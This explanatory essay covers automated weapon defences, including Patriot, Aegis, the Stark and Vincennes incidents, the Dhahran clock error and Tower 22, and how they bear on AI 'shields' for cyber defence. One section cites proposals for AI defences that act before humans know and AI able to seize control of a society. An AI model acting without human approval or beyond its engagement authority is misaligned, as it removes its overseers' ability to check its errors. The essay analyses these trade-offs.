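# Delegating the decision to fire to machines: Aegis, Patriot, Dead Hand and what they teach about AI shields

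## What it means to let a machine decide to fire

An automated defence is a system of sensors, computers and weapons that can find an incoming threat and fire on it with little or no help from a person. Safeguard, the first American defence against ballistic missiles, worked largely this way in the 1970s. The US Army's Patriot missile batteries and the US Navy's Aegis warships have had automatic modes since the 1980s, and the Soviet Union applied a related idea to nuclear retaliation in Perimeter, which Western writers nicknamed Dead Hand. These systems have stopped real missiles, but they have also shot down friendly and civilian aircraft and sometimes let a missile through. Governments now plan software that would defend computer networks in a similar way, and the older weapons provide the best-documented evidence of what happens when a machine decides to fire.

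### From detection to firing

An engagement is the act of firing on a target or otherwise neutralizing it, and it comes near the end of a chain of steps. A radar first detects an object by picking up an echo that stands out from the background. The computer then opens a track, which is the system's record of that object, and updates the object's position, speed and heading with each new echo. Interference between radars can produce a convincing track of an object that does not exist.

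The software next classifies the track as an aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile or other kind of object, based on features such as its speed, altitude and the shape of its path. Identification then establishes whose object it is. The decision whether to engage comes after these steps. It depends on the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a crew may use force, and on who holds engagement authority, the right to order an engagement. A person, a headquarters or a machine can hold that authority. If the decision is to engage, the system fires, and in some systems the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

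*Patriot Wars* (2017) includes a chart of the Patriot's decision cycle. Its author, John Hawley, is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had by then worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In the chart, the radar detects and classifies, while people contribute "outside information and context", which might be a flight plan or a call from a neighbouring unit. The human contribution is easy to overrate, because an officer who sees a track labelled "missile" is deciding what to do about a missile, even if the object is something else, unless something makes the officer doubt the label.

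Identification relies heavily on IFF (Identification Friend or Foe). The ship or battery sends a radio query, and a device called a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft answers with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code, or the aircraft may be neutral and have no military codes. Despite its name, IFF identifies only friends, and "foe" is an inference from the lack of a reply. Missiles do not answer IFF queries, so if the computer wrongly classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile and the aircraft's transponder has failed, the silence seems to confirm that it is a missile.

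### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automatic weapons use three phrases to describe a person's role in the decision to fire. When a person is "in the loop", the machine cannot fire until that person approves. When a person is "on the loop", also called supervisory control, the machine fires unless that person stops it. When a person is "out of the loop", the machine fires and no one can intervene in time.

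The quickest way to tell whether a person is in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, no missile launches unless the operator acts, so the operator is in the loop. In its automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, because the system fires unless the operator halts the engagement before launch. The operator can also abort the missile in flight. When people are out of the loop, they contribute only before the radar detects anything, by writing the software, setting its limits and switching it on.

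Hawley describes control as a continuum from fully manual operation to full autonomy, and real systems don't fit neatly into the named positions along it. Safeguard needed a person's approval to begin, after which the computer mostly controlled the battle. A person was therefore in the loop for the battle as a whole, but hardly for any single shot.

A system's place on the scale can also shift without any change to its settings. An operator who has a veto but only two seconds to use it is out of the loop in practice, and so is one who approves whatever the screen shows. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias". Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" a fully automated one. He adds that the American requirement of "positive human control" over such weapons has never had a clear definition,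 and that officials have treated it as met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. Hawley is only one insider, and he has a grievance, having warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992 without result. But his point about definitions doesn't depend on that grievance, because a rule that only requires a person to be present can be met without any real check on the machine.

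Design matters as much as training. In Hawley's account, Patriot's automatic mode was mostly "all-or-none". Operators could let it run or stop it, but had few points at which they could steer an engagement already under way. In a system with more such points, the operator would still formally be on the loop but would be much more involved in the decision to fire.

### Why anyone would automate this

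The main reason is time. A rough estimate of how long a crew has for judgment needs three quantities:

time for judgment = (distance at detection ÷ closing speed) − time the interceptor needs

The closing speed is the rate at which the gap between the threat and its target shrinks. Suppose a radar detects an object 100 kilometres away, and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to launch and reach it while it is still a safe distance away. These numbers do not describe any particular weapon.

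| Closing speed | Time until arrival | Time left for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 250 metres per second (about an airliner's speed) | 400 seconds | 375 seconds |
| 1,000 metres per second | 100 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 2,000 metres per second | 50 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 4,000 metres per second | 25 seconds | none |

The time for judgment, in the right-hand column, falls faster than the warning time in the middle one. When the missile's speed doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 metres per second, the warning time halves but the time for judgment drops by two thirds, because the interceptor needs 25 seconds at either speed. Detecting the missile at a shorter distance also leaves less time. A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close, and if it appears at 25 kilometres and 500 metres per second, the crew again has 25 seconds to judge.

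Even that figure overstates the time the crew has to decide, because it includes the time needed to build and classify a track, send an IFF query, read the display and speak to a headquarters. A person can do some of this in 375 seconds but almost none of it in 25. This is why Hawley, who is not an enthusiast for automatic fire, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for direct in-the-loop control.

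The calculation pushes designers towards on-the-loop control. Automation solves the problem of speed, but it leaves the operator with a harder task than the one it took over, and people do that task badly. The operator has to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens, keep track of the wider situation, and spot the one case in which the machine is wrong. Hawley calls reliable supervision of this kind, in many respects, an unreasonable expectation.

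### Two ways to be wrong

A defence can make two kinds of error. A false engagement is firing on something that was not a threat; when it hits one's own side, soldiers call it fratricide. A missed engagement is failing to fire on a threat, or firing too late.

Reducing one tends to raise the other. Imagine a computer that gives every track a score for how much it resembles a missile, and fires when the score passes a threshold. Some aircraft will look like missiles on the radar and some missiles will look like aircraft, so the scores overlap. With a strict threshold the computer might fire on 80 out of 100 real missiles and on 1 out of 100 harmless aircraft. Loosen the threshold and it might fire on 98 of the missiles, but also on 10 of the aircraft. The missed engagements have fallen from 20 to 2 and the false ones have risen tenfold. (The figures are invented, but any overlap in the scores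 produces the same pattern.)

Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on the base rate, the share of detected objects that are threats. If a thousand aircraft pass for every missile, even the strict setting fires on ten aircraft for each missile.

According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode borrowed its engagement logic from Safeguard, which was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and a defender facing such an attack would accept a great deal of risk. Patriot works lower down, in air it shares with friendly aircraft, where it is much more likely to misclassify what it detects. Hawley calls its software "brittle" in that setting, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

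Better information can reduce both errors at once, because it makes the two sets of scores overlap less. A second sensor helps. So does observing the target for longer, but the fastest threats leave no time for that.

The same trade-off arises when engagement authority moves from one group of people to another. After Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Air Force withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. False engagements stopped. But a ballistic missile often left too little time to ask for approval, so the decision, as Hawley puts it, "took Patriot out of the fight". By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. If they had, the order might well have been blamed for a missed engagement.

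### From active shields to AI shields

An AI shield is a defensive system in which AI detects threats and has the authority to stop them itself. The idea is older than the technology, and appears in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that could build things molecule by molecule. Drexler worried that some of these machines could also copy themselves and spread like a pest. Drexler thought that a worldwide ban would be almost impossible to verify, and that "no fixed wall" would hold against organized malice. The book instead proposes tiny machines that would hunt the dangerous ones, somewhat as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Drexler called any automated defence of this kind an "active shield", to distinguish it from a wall.

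A later chapter applies the term "active shield" to missile defence. Drexler imagined a system in space that would detect a mass launch, assess it as an attempted first strike, and try to destroy the missiles. It would fire only at mass launches, so its owner could not use it to attack or to blockade space, and its builders could even make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. No general would command it day to day, and it would be an obstacle to armies in the way a sea or a mountain range is. From this example, Drexler defined an active shield more broadly as "any automated or semiautomated system designed to protect without threatening".

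Drexler wanted the generals out of the loop to reassure rivals, not to gain speed. Rivals fear "human whim deciding when to fire", whereas foreign inspectors could examine a machine's design and satisfy themselves about what it would not do. On this view, requiring a person's approval is a liability. The argument is serious, but such a shield could err both by failing to fire and by firing wrongly. A shield that ignores anything short of a mass attack would let a single missile pass, and if its assessment were wrong, nobody would have the standing to overrule it. Drexler saw part of the difficulty, noting that a dozen backup parts are no help if they all share one design error, and proposed using diverse designs and testing them extensively in contests between prototype shields and prototype threats. The comparison with white blood cells is also apt in a less comforting way, since immune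 systems sometimes attack the body they protect.

Among present government plans, the closest to such a shield is in computer security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is working on a national programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response", as the NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it. "Agentic" refers to AI that carries out a chain of actions by itself instead of only answering questions. *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the plans include AI agents that find and fix weaknesses on their own, and automatic, nationwide blocking of known malicious domains and networks. The NCSC's reasoning is again about time. It argues that AI has cut some steps of an attack from weeks to minutes, which leaves defenders less time to respond.

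In this setting, an engagement means blocking an address, cutting a computer off from its network or changing a firewall. A false engagement blocks someone who was doing nothing wrong. The damage may be easier to repair than in missile defence, and the US Army is counting on that. For Project Griffin, its pilot programme for AI agents that take defensive actions themselves, the Army wants a master kill switch, an undo function and the ability to tell real threats from false positives, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). A missile crew can use an abort command only during the seconds that the interceptor is in flight, and cannot undo a hit.

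Other proposals go further. A *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article (2025) calls for a "digital immune system" for the United States, trained on everything from phishing emails to malicious DNA designs, that would respond "before humans even know something is wrong". That design leaves people out of the loop from the start. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) considers using defensive AI against other AI systems powerful enough to seize control of a society. It points out that the defender, unlike the attacker, would have to obey the law, and that what the law allows depends on what kind of body the defender is. An AI working as a private security company could do little outside its clients' servers. An AI police force could act only after a crime and only on its own territory, and an AI army that acted abroad might start a war. These are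 questions of engagement authority, though the essay does not use the term.

Otto and SammyDMartin also argue that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in even one domain that suffices for a takeover. Anyone who believes that will want a very loose threshold for firing, since a single missed engagement could lead to a takeover. But a looser threshold makes false engagements more frequent, and an AI with wide powers to act could do a lot of harm through them.

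Requiring a person's approval before such a system fires delays the shot by a few seconds, but it gives someone who may know something the sensors cannot detect the chance to say no. Whether that chance is worth the delay depends on how often people in that position have caught the machine's mistakes, how often they have approved them, and how often they have added mistakes of their own. Missile crews have been learning the answers with live weapons since the 1980s.

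## When the defence failed to fire: Stark, Dhahran and Tower 22

The strongest evidence for automatic defence comes from missed engagements, especially those in which a crew never fired weapons that might have stopped the attack. This happened in 1987 aboard USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf.

### USS Stark, May 1987

Iraq and Iran were at war and were both attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, where American crews treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. On the evening of 17 May, Stark was in international waters, 20 nautical miles outside Iran's declared war zone, when an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two French-made, sea-skimming Exocet missiles at it. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The pilot had ostensibly mistaken the frigate for an Iranian vessel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

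Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released without the investigators' opinions. An American radar plane was already tracking the Mirage. At about 20:15, Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told the officer running the combat information centre, where the crew controls the weapons, to watch the Mirage closely.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The sailor who operates the ship's automatic gun leaves for the toilet. |
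| 20:57 | The captain goes to his cabin. |
| 21:01 | A radar operator begins to track the Mirage continuously. |
| 21:03 | With the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, the operator asks to send a standard radio warning. The officer answers, "No, wait". |
| 21:05 | The Mirage turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles. Nobody notices. |
| 21:07 | The Mirage fires its first missile. A lookout sees a bright light and reports it as something on the surface. The officer notices the turn. |
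| 21:08 | The crew sends two radio warnings. The Mirage fires again. |
| 21:09 | The lookout reports a missile, but the report does not reach the officer. Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart. |

Eight minutes, a long time in missile defence, passed between the start of continuous tracking and the first hit, about four of them after the Mirage had turned. The crew had identified the aircraft correctly and knew it could carry Exocets with a range of about 38 nautical miles. They were wrong only about what the pilot would do. Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day, according to a 1988 U.S. Naval Institute analysis, and radar-plane crews labelled them "strike support" rather than "hostile".

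Software working from the same labels would probably also have predicted that the Mirage would fly past. But it would have detected the turn at once, which could have given the officer about two more minutes. He might not have used them. The ship already had an automatic missile alarm, and its operator had switched off the sound. The operator later said that the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from other work.

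Another crew had handled the same situation well, which showed that people were fast enough for this task if they took the aircraft seriously. Three days earlier, according to the U.S. Naval Institute analysis, a Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz. The ship's crew radioed the pilot and, while they waited for a reply, turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The Mirage never turned towards them.

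Stark matters to the argument about automation mainly because of its Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun built to shoot down missiles in their last seconds of flight. In automatic mode, the gun needs no order from the crew. Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He also said, in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, that the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile struck. But Sharp found that the gun stayed in stand-by for the whole attack, and that nobody had put it even into its manual anti-aircraft mode.

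Brindel's reason for avoiding automatic mode was sensible, because on most evenings in the Gulf a false engagement was the greater danger. The mistake on 17 May was to leave the setting unchanged as an armed aircraft approached.

It is less certain that the gun would have saved the ship in automatic. It had been failing one of its tests intermittently because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for calibration since 22 March, so that check was overdue. Brindel's weapons staff had told him that the gun still worked in an emergency mode. The missiles also came in from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, close to the edge of the arc in which the Phalanx could fire, and Stark held its course throughout. According to the U.S. Naval Institute analysis, the gun might have stopped both missiles if it had been in automatic and the ship had turned. Turning the ship would still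 have required someone in the combat information centre to recognise the threat.

### How the rules changed in the Gulf

Sharp judged the rules of engagement "sufficient to enable Stark to defend herself". They made it a captain's duty to take all possible measures to protect his ship, and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp blamed the ship's leadership and the state of its watch. The captain and the officer in the combat information centre both left the Navy with reprimands.

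Washington revised the rules anyway. The day after the attack, the White House announced that American ships would fire on Iraqi or Iranian aircraft "flying in a pattern which indicates hostile intent" unless they gave adequate notice of their intentions, according to the statement held by the Reagan Library (1987). However, The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) reported that Harold Bernsen, the admiral in charge of the ships, described a heightened alert under unchanged rules and said, "We are not out here to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately". New rules were in force by the time Sharp reported on 12 June.

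Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the revision a year later in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The revision clarified that commanders could act when an aircraft showed hostile intent, and Crowe wrote that the Navy had stressed to commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at. In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice telling pilots over the Gulf to be ready to identify themselves on certain radio frequencies. It warned that aircraft that did not answer, or that flew in a threatening way, might come under fire.

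Captains already had most of this authority, but their superiors' expectations changed, and an aircraft's silence counted more heavily against it. In effect, the Navy lowered the threshold for firing without changing any software. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, official investigators counted "the thought of the Stark incident" among the human factors, according to a 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article.

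### Dhahran, February 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery defending the air base there was switched on and had missiles ready, but it never fired. The automation itself failed because of a fault in how the computer converted the time.

After Patriot's radar first detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be a moment later and sets a small region around that point, called the range gate. The radar then processes only what it finds inside the gate. If the object is there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and can then engage it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the real missile.

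The prediction depends on the target's speed and on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. It runs on for ever, as 0.000110011001100…, and Patriot's registers had room for only 24 bits. Cutting the number off after 23 places leaves a small error in every tick of the clock:

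error per tick = 0.1 − (838,860 ÷ 8,388,608) ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. A hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million ticks, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

This agrees with the figure of 0.3433 seconds in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office's staff examined the Patriot code, confirmed the Army's explanation of the failure and calculated how far the gate would drift.

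| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift is the clock error multiplied by the target's speed, so a shift of 687 metres implies a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere in the same report, the GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second), which would make the shift about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the conclusion, because the GAO estimated that a Scud would fall outside the gate after about 20 hours of continuous running, and this battery had run for five times as long.

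The computer lost the Scud before there was an engagement to approve, so it made no difference whether the crew was in the loop, on it or removed from the decision entirely. Even an alert operator could not have corrected the gate by hand in the seconds available.

Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, could have prevented the failure. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Because the error grows steadily and Patriot loses a Scud at a shift of 50 per cent, the office could have calculated a limit of 20 hours, but nobody there did. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long. Engineers released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that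 meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the Scud struck.

The assumption about running times came from the original design. Engineers had built Patriot to fight aircraft in Europe, where it would stay in one place for only a few hours before moving. But in Saudi Arabia it operated in one place for days, against missiles that flew more than twice as fast. The error was also hard to notice in normal use, because a drifting gate has no visible effect until a missile arrives, while a false engagement leaves a wreck to investigate. The Israelis found the error because they had attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down unexpectedly.

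### Tower 22, January 2024

Tower 22 is a small American base in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. Early on 28 January 2024 a militia's attack drone hit its living quarters while most of the 350 troops were asleep. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70.

A day after the attack, two US officials said in The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* that the defenders had mistaken the drone for an American one returning to the base at the same time. The following week, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* instead reported the military's initial assessment that the drone had probably flown too low for the radar to pick up.

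The Army's full investigation supports neither version. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, although the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. At 5:30 the watch team was following the American drone as it came in to land. A minute later an unknown object appeared on radar, approaching from the south. The team kept its attention and its main camera on the friendly drone, and nobody assessed the new track or told the base to take cover. The explosion came at 5:35. The returning drone had distracted the team, but the investigators did not find that anyone had looked at the attacker and judged it friendly.

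It is still unclear what the crew saw. The soldiers on watch told investigators that they had not noticed the drone. They had noticed two objects, but took them for birds or thought they were too far away to matter. Their radars could not distinguish drones from other objects. An airman who had served at the base the year before told The Intercept (2024) that one of the base's radars was "broken 80 percent of the time".

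The watch team had other handicaps. It was working a 12-hour night shift, and the investigators found "cumulative exhaustion". An enlisted soldier was in charge instead of an officer, and the team did not feel entitled to make important decisions. About 90 minutes before the strike, intelligence staff had passed on a warning that militias were openly discussing an attack. In response, the base's second-in-command told the team to "stay vigilant".

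Giving an automatic system authority to fire would have achieved little at Tower 22, because the base had no weapon that could shoot a drone down. Army Central, the regional headquarters, had refused a request for one four months earlier because the only system available was needed for training in the United States. The base had only electronic equipment for disabling drones or pushing them off course. An automatic system would not have been tired, unsure of its authority or busy watching another drone land, and it could have switched this equipment on within seconds of the first radar contact. But the troops had already struggled to stop smaller drones with the equipment, and jamming at that moment might have brought down the American drone as well.

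The soldiers needed an alarm more than they needed a faster shot. A siren triggered by any unidentified object on a course for the base would have given them up to four minutes to reach the bunkers. Losing some sleep to a false alarm is much less serious than firing a missile at the wrong aircraft, so the threshold for a siren can be much looser than the threshold for a weapon. But a siren that sounded for every bird would soon have been switched off, like the missile alarm on Stark, and making it more selective would have required a better radar. The base had also asked for a better radar, but higher commanders had turned the request down.

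On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone strike killed six more American troops, all Army reservists, at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army has investigated and briefed the families, but Senator Tammy Baldwin was still seeking the findings in August. She asked the defence secretary for them in July (Baldwin, 2026), then wrote to the regional commander in August. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether a quicker decision would have saved anyone.

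## USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, a little over a year after the attack on Stark, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Iran Air Flight 655 was climbing along its usual route from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. Officers on the cruiser believed it was an F-14 fighter diving at them, although the ship's computers had tracked it correctly since take-off. People were firmly in the loop for this false engagement, since the missiles could not launch until several of them had pressed the right buttons.

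Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the U.S. Department of Defense published his report with his superiors' comments. His team used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the radar's measurements and most of the crew's button presses almost to the second. The tapes did not cover the consoles of the captain, Will Rogers, and his two senior advisers.

### What Aegis did and what it left to people

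Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and missiles in one system. In *AEGIS*, Flanagan and Luke described the first cruisers that carried it as the main surface protection for aircraft carrier groups, which usually sail in open ocean. The Navy still uses a much-updated version, and a cruiser equipped with it shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

In 1988 the radar measured the distance, direction and height of aircraft around the ship, and the computer calculated their course and speed. The system also sent IFF queries, which an aircraft can answer in several modes. Mode II is for military aircraft, but both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, so a Mode III reply was only weak evidence that an aircraft was an airliner.

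Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and the ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that identification was "still a matter for human judgment". The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* (1988) quoted a description of Aegis as "all automatic, with one exception", which was identification.

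The captain and his advisers sat before four large screens that showed a flat map of symbols. A line on each symbol gave the object's direction and speed, and an operator could add a short label such as "F-14". The screens could not show altitude. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to look down at a small read-out on a console and watch how the number changed.

A separate computer applied what the Navy calls doctrine. The naval historian Norman Friedman explains in Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty* that doctrine is software that the crew controls on board. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, so a captain can decide in advance how the system will treat a certain kind of track. Fogarty listed the rules in force on 3 July. Censors blacked out parts of the list, but several rules are legible.

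| Rule | Condition (distances in nautical miles) | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogation | Any track more than 5 miles away, up to a censored limit | Send IFF queries once a minute |
| Identification | An unidentified aircraft at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet, flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots | Label it "assumed enemy" |
| First air warning | An inbound aircraft at 45 to 55 miles | Alert an operator |
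| Second air warning | An inbound aircraft at 15 to 30 miles | Alert an operator |

Flight 655 flew through both warning bands. Fogarty nevertheless recorded that no target set off an alert during the engagement, and gave no reason.

Rules like those in the table move Aegis from manual towards automatic operation. In fully manual operation, people take every step towards firing. With these rules, the computer queries, labels and warns, but people still decide whether to fire. In fully automatic operation, a captain facing an all-out attack could give the system complete control of weapons and sensors, according to the popular book *Moths to the Flame*. The crew could also set weapons separately. Vincennes had two Phalanx guns, the type that had stayed in stand-by on Stark. That morning, one was in automatic with "hold fire" switched on, and the other was out of order.

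### From the gun battle to the launch

The Navy had sent Vincennes to the Gulf at short notice, mainly because Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles near the strait. The ship skipped two of the usual preparatory exercises to get there quickly. Intelligence officers had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had just moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield its air force shared with airliners.

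On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the strait. At about 9:15 one group fired towards the cruiser's helicopter. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery headed for the boats at high speed and opened fire at 9:43. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late. The times below are three hours ahead of Greenwich, and the distances are in nautical miles from Vincennes.

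| Time | Airliner's distance and altitude | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | The radar detects the aircraft. An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy", as orders require for every track from Iran. |
| 9:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew sends the first radio warning. |
| 9:50 | 34 miles, 6,200 feet | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14. The forward gun jams. |
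| 9:51 | 28 miles, about 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. The task force commander agrees, but orders a warning first. |
| 9:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire. |
| 9:53 | 16 miles, 11,200 feet | Late in this minute, an operator begins to report a descent, and Rogers decides to fire. |
| 9:54:05 | about 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key. |
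| 9:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship. |
| 9:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits. |

Fogarty counted seven minutes and eight seconds from detection to impact. Nearly three minutes passed before Rogers learned of a possible threat, and he decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after that. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, put the time for the final decision at less than a minute. Rogers wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, because his own missiles became less effective at short range and Iran's Maverick missiles could reach about 13 miles.

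He then focused mostly on the boats. When the forward gun jammed, the crew swung the ship round at 30 knots to aim the rear one, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. So many people were using the internal voice circuit that it kept degrading, and the crew had to switch to another.

### How the airliner became an F-14

The first mistake came from the IFF equipment. Like the Patriot radar at Dhahran, it filtered out everything outside a range gate, but an operator had to move this gate by hand. He left it over the airfield at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away.

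The weather made this worse, because a layer of air near the sea was carrying radio waves unusually far, an effect called ducting. The ship received a Mode II reply with the code 1100, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. Iranian F-14s had used that code before. The operator attributed the reply to the airliner and announced a possible F-14.

The main computer, which linked IFF replies to tracks automatically, never made that match. For Flight 655 it recorded only Mode III, code 6760, which the tower had assigned. Several people nevertheless later remembered seeing the military code on their displays.

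The identification operator checked the airline timetable. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, explains in *The Fog of War* that the crew missed the flight's listing partly because the room was dark, the aircraft was late and the schedule crossed a time zone. At 9:51 another officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, but nobody rechecked the identification.

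Crowe did not consider the false IFF reading critical. Without it, he argued, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. This argument is only partly convincing, because the task force commander, who might have objected to the shot, gave the F-14 identification as one of his reasons for agreeing to it. If Crowe was right about Rogers, much of the fault lay in the order to assume that every aircraft from Iran, including airliners, was hostile. Crist promised to have that order corrected.

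The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, which seemed to confirm the label. Fogarty counted five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. The task force told arriving ships in its briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. The pilot, Mohsen Rezaian, was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the civil frequency either.

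Even a pilot who heard the warnings might not have known they were for him, because they addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course, speed and position. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* (1993), the Navy later reported to the International Civil Aviation Organization that only one warning made clear which aircraft it was for. The frigate USS Sides sent that warning, which included an IFF code, about 40 seconds before the launch. American ships in the Gulf had one radio each for civil frequencies, and retuning it could take more than an hour, so their crews could not readily call air traffic control.

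Crews also aimed their missile-guidance radar at suspicious aircraft. This worked as a warning to fighters, which could detect the beam and usually turned back. Airliners normally had no equipment to detect it, so one that kept flying steadily would look like a determined attacker.

Recent experience also gave crews good reason to expect a challenged aircraft to be military. In the month before the shooting, American ships challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those aircraft, 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. Airliners were very common in that sky, but crews had rarely needed to challenge them. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Omani air traffic centre alone.

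### The false reports of a descent

The altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the petty officer who coordinated the air picture began announcing that it was descending, though it never descended before the missiles hit it. He repeated this at every gap in the conversation, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. Three others on watch agreed with him, though perhaps only because they had heard him.

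Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, and drew on their idea of "scenario fulfillment" to suggest that the petty officer, once convinced that an F-14 was attacking, may have unconsciously altered the readings to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer called out the shrinking distance and listeners mistook the numbers for altitudes, or that he confused the two himself.

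Cox prefers a third explanation. Vincennes briefly tracked the airliner as 4474 before adopting Sides's number for it, 4131. The number 4474 then passed to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. In this account, Rogers asked about 4474 and received an answer that correctly described the American jet, not the airliner.

Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks between the ships' computers, and the U.S. Naval Institute objects that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the second 4474 could have influenced him. He had, but he held fire at 20 miles and made a fresh decision about a minute later. One detail on the tapes also fits Cox's explanation. A Vincennes operator briefly selected the distant jet, which was flying at 448 knots, and the ship later reported the supposed F-14's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner had been flying at about 380. The similarity could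 be a coincidence, and the tapes don't establish what the crew said to one another.

The crew could have caught the error in a second or two. Rogers had seated his best air-defence officer beside him, and Crist found that a glance at the console in front of that officer would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The officer, who was also handling the radio link to headquarters, later said he had "no reason to doubt" the people he worked with. His move had left a less experienced officer at the main air-defence console, which removed another check. That officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while trying to assign a weapon, and a missile operator asked for a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system provided one. Several people had to approve the launch, but each was working to complete the shot, and none was independently checking what the target was.

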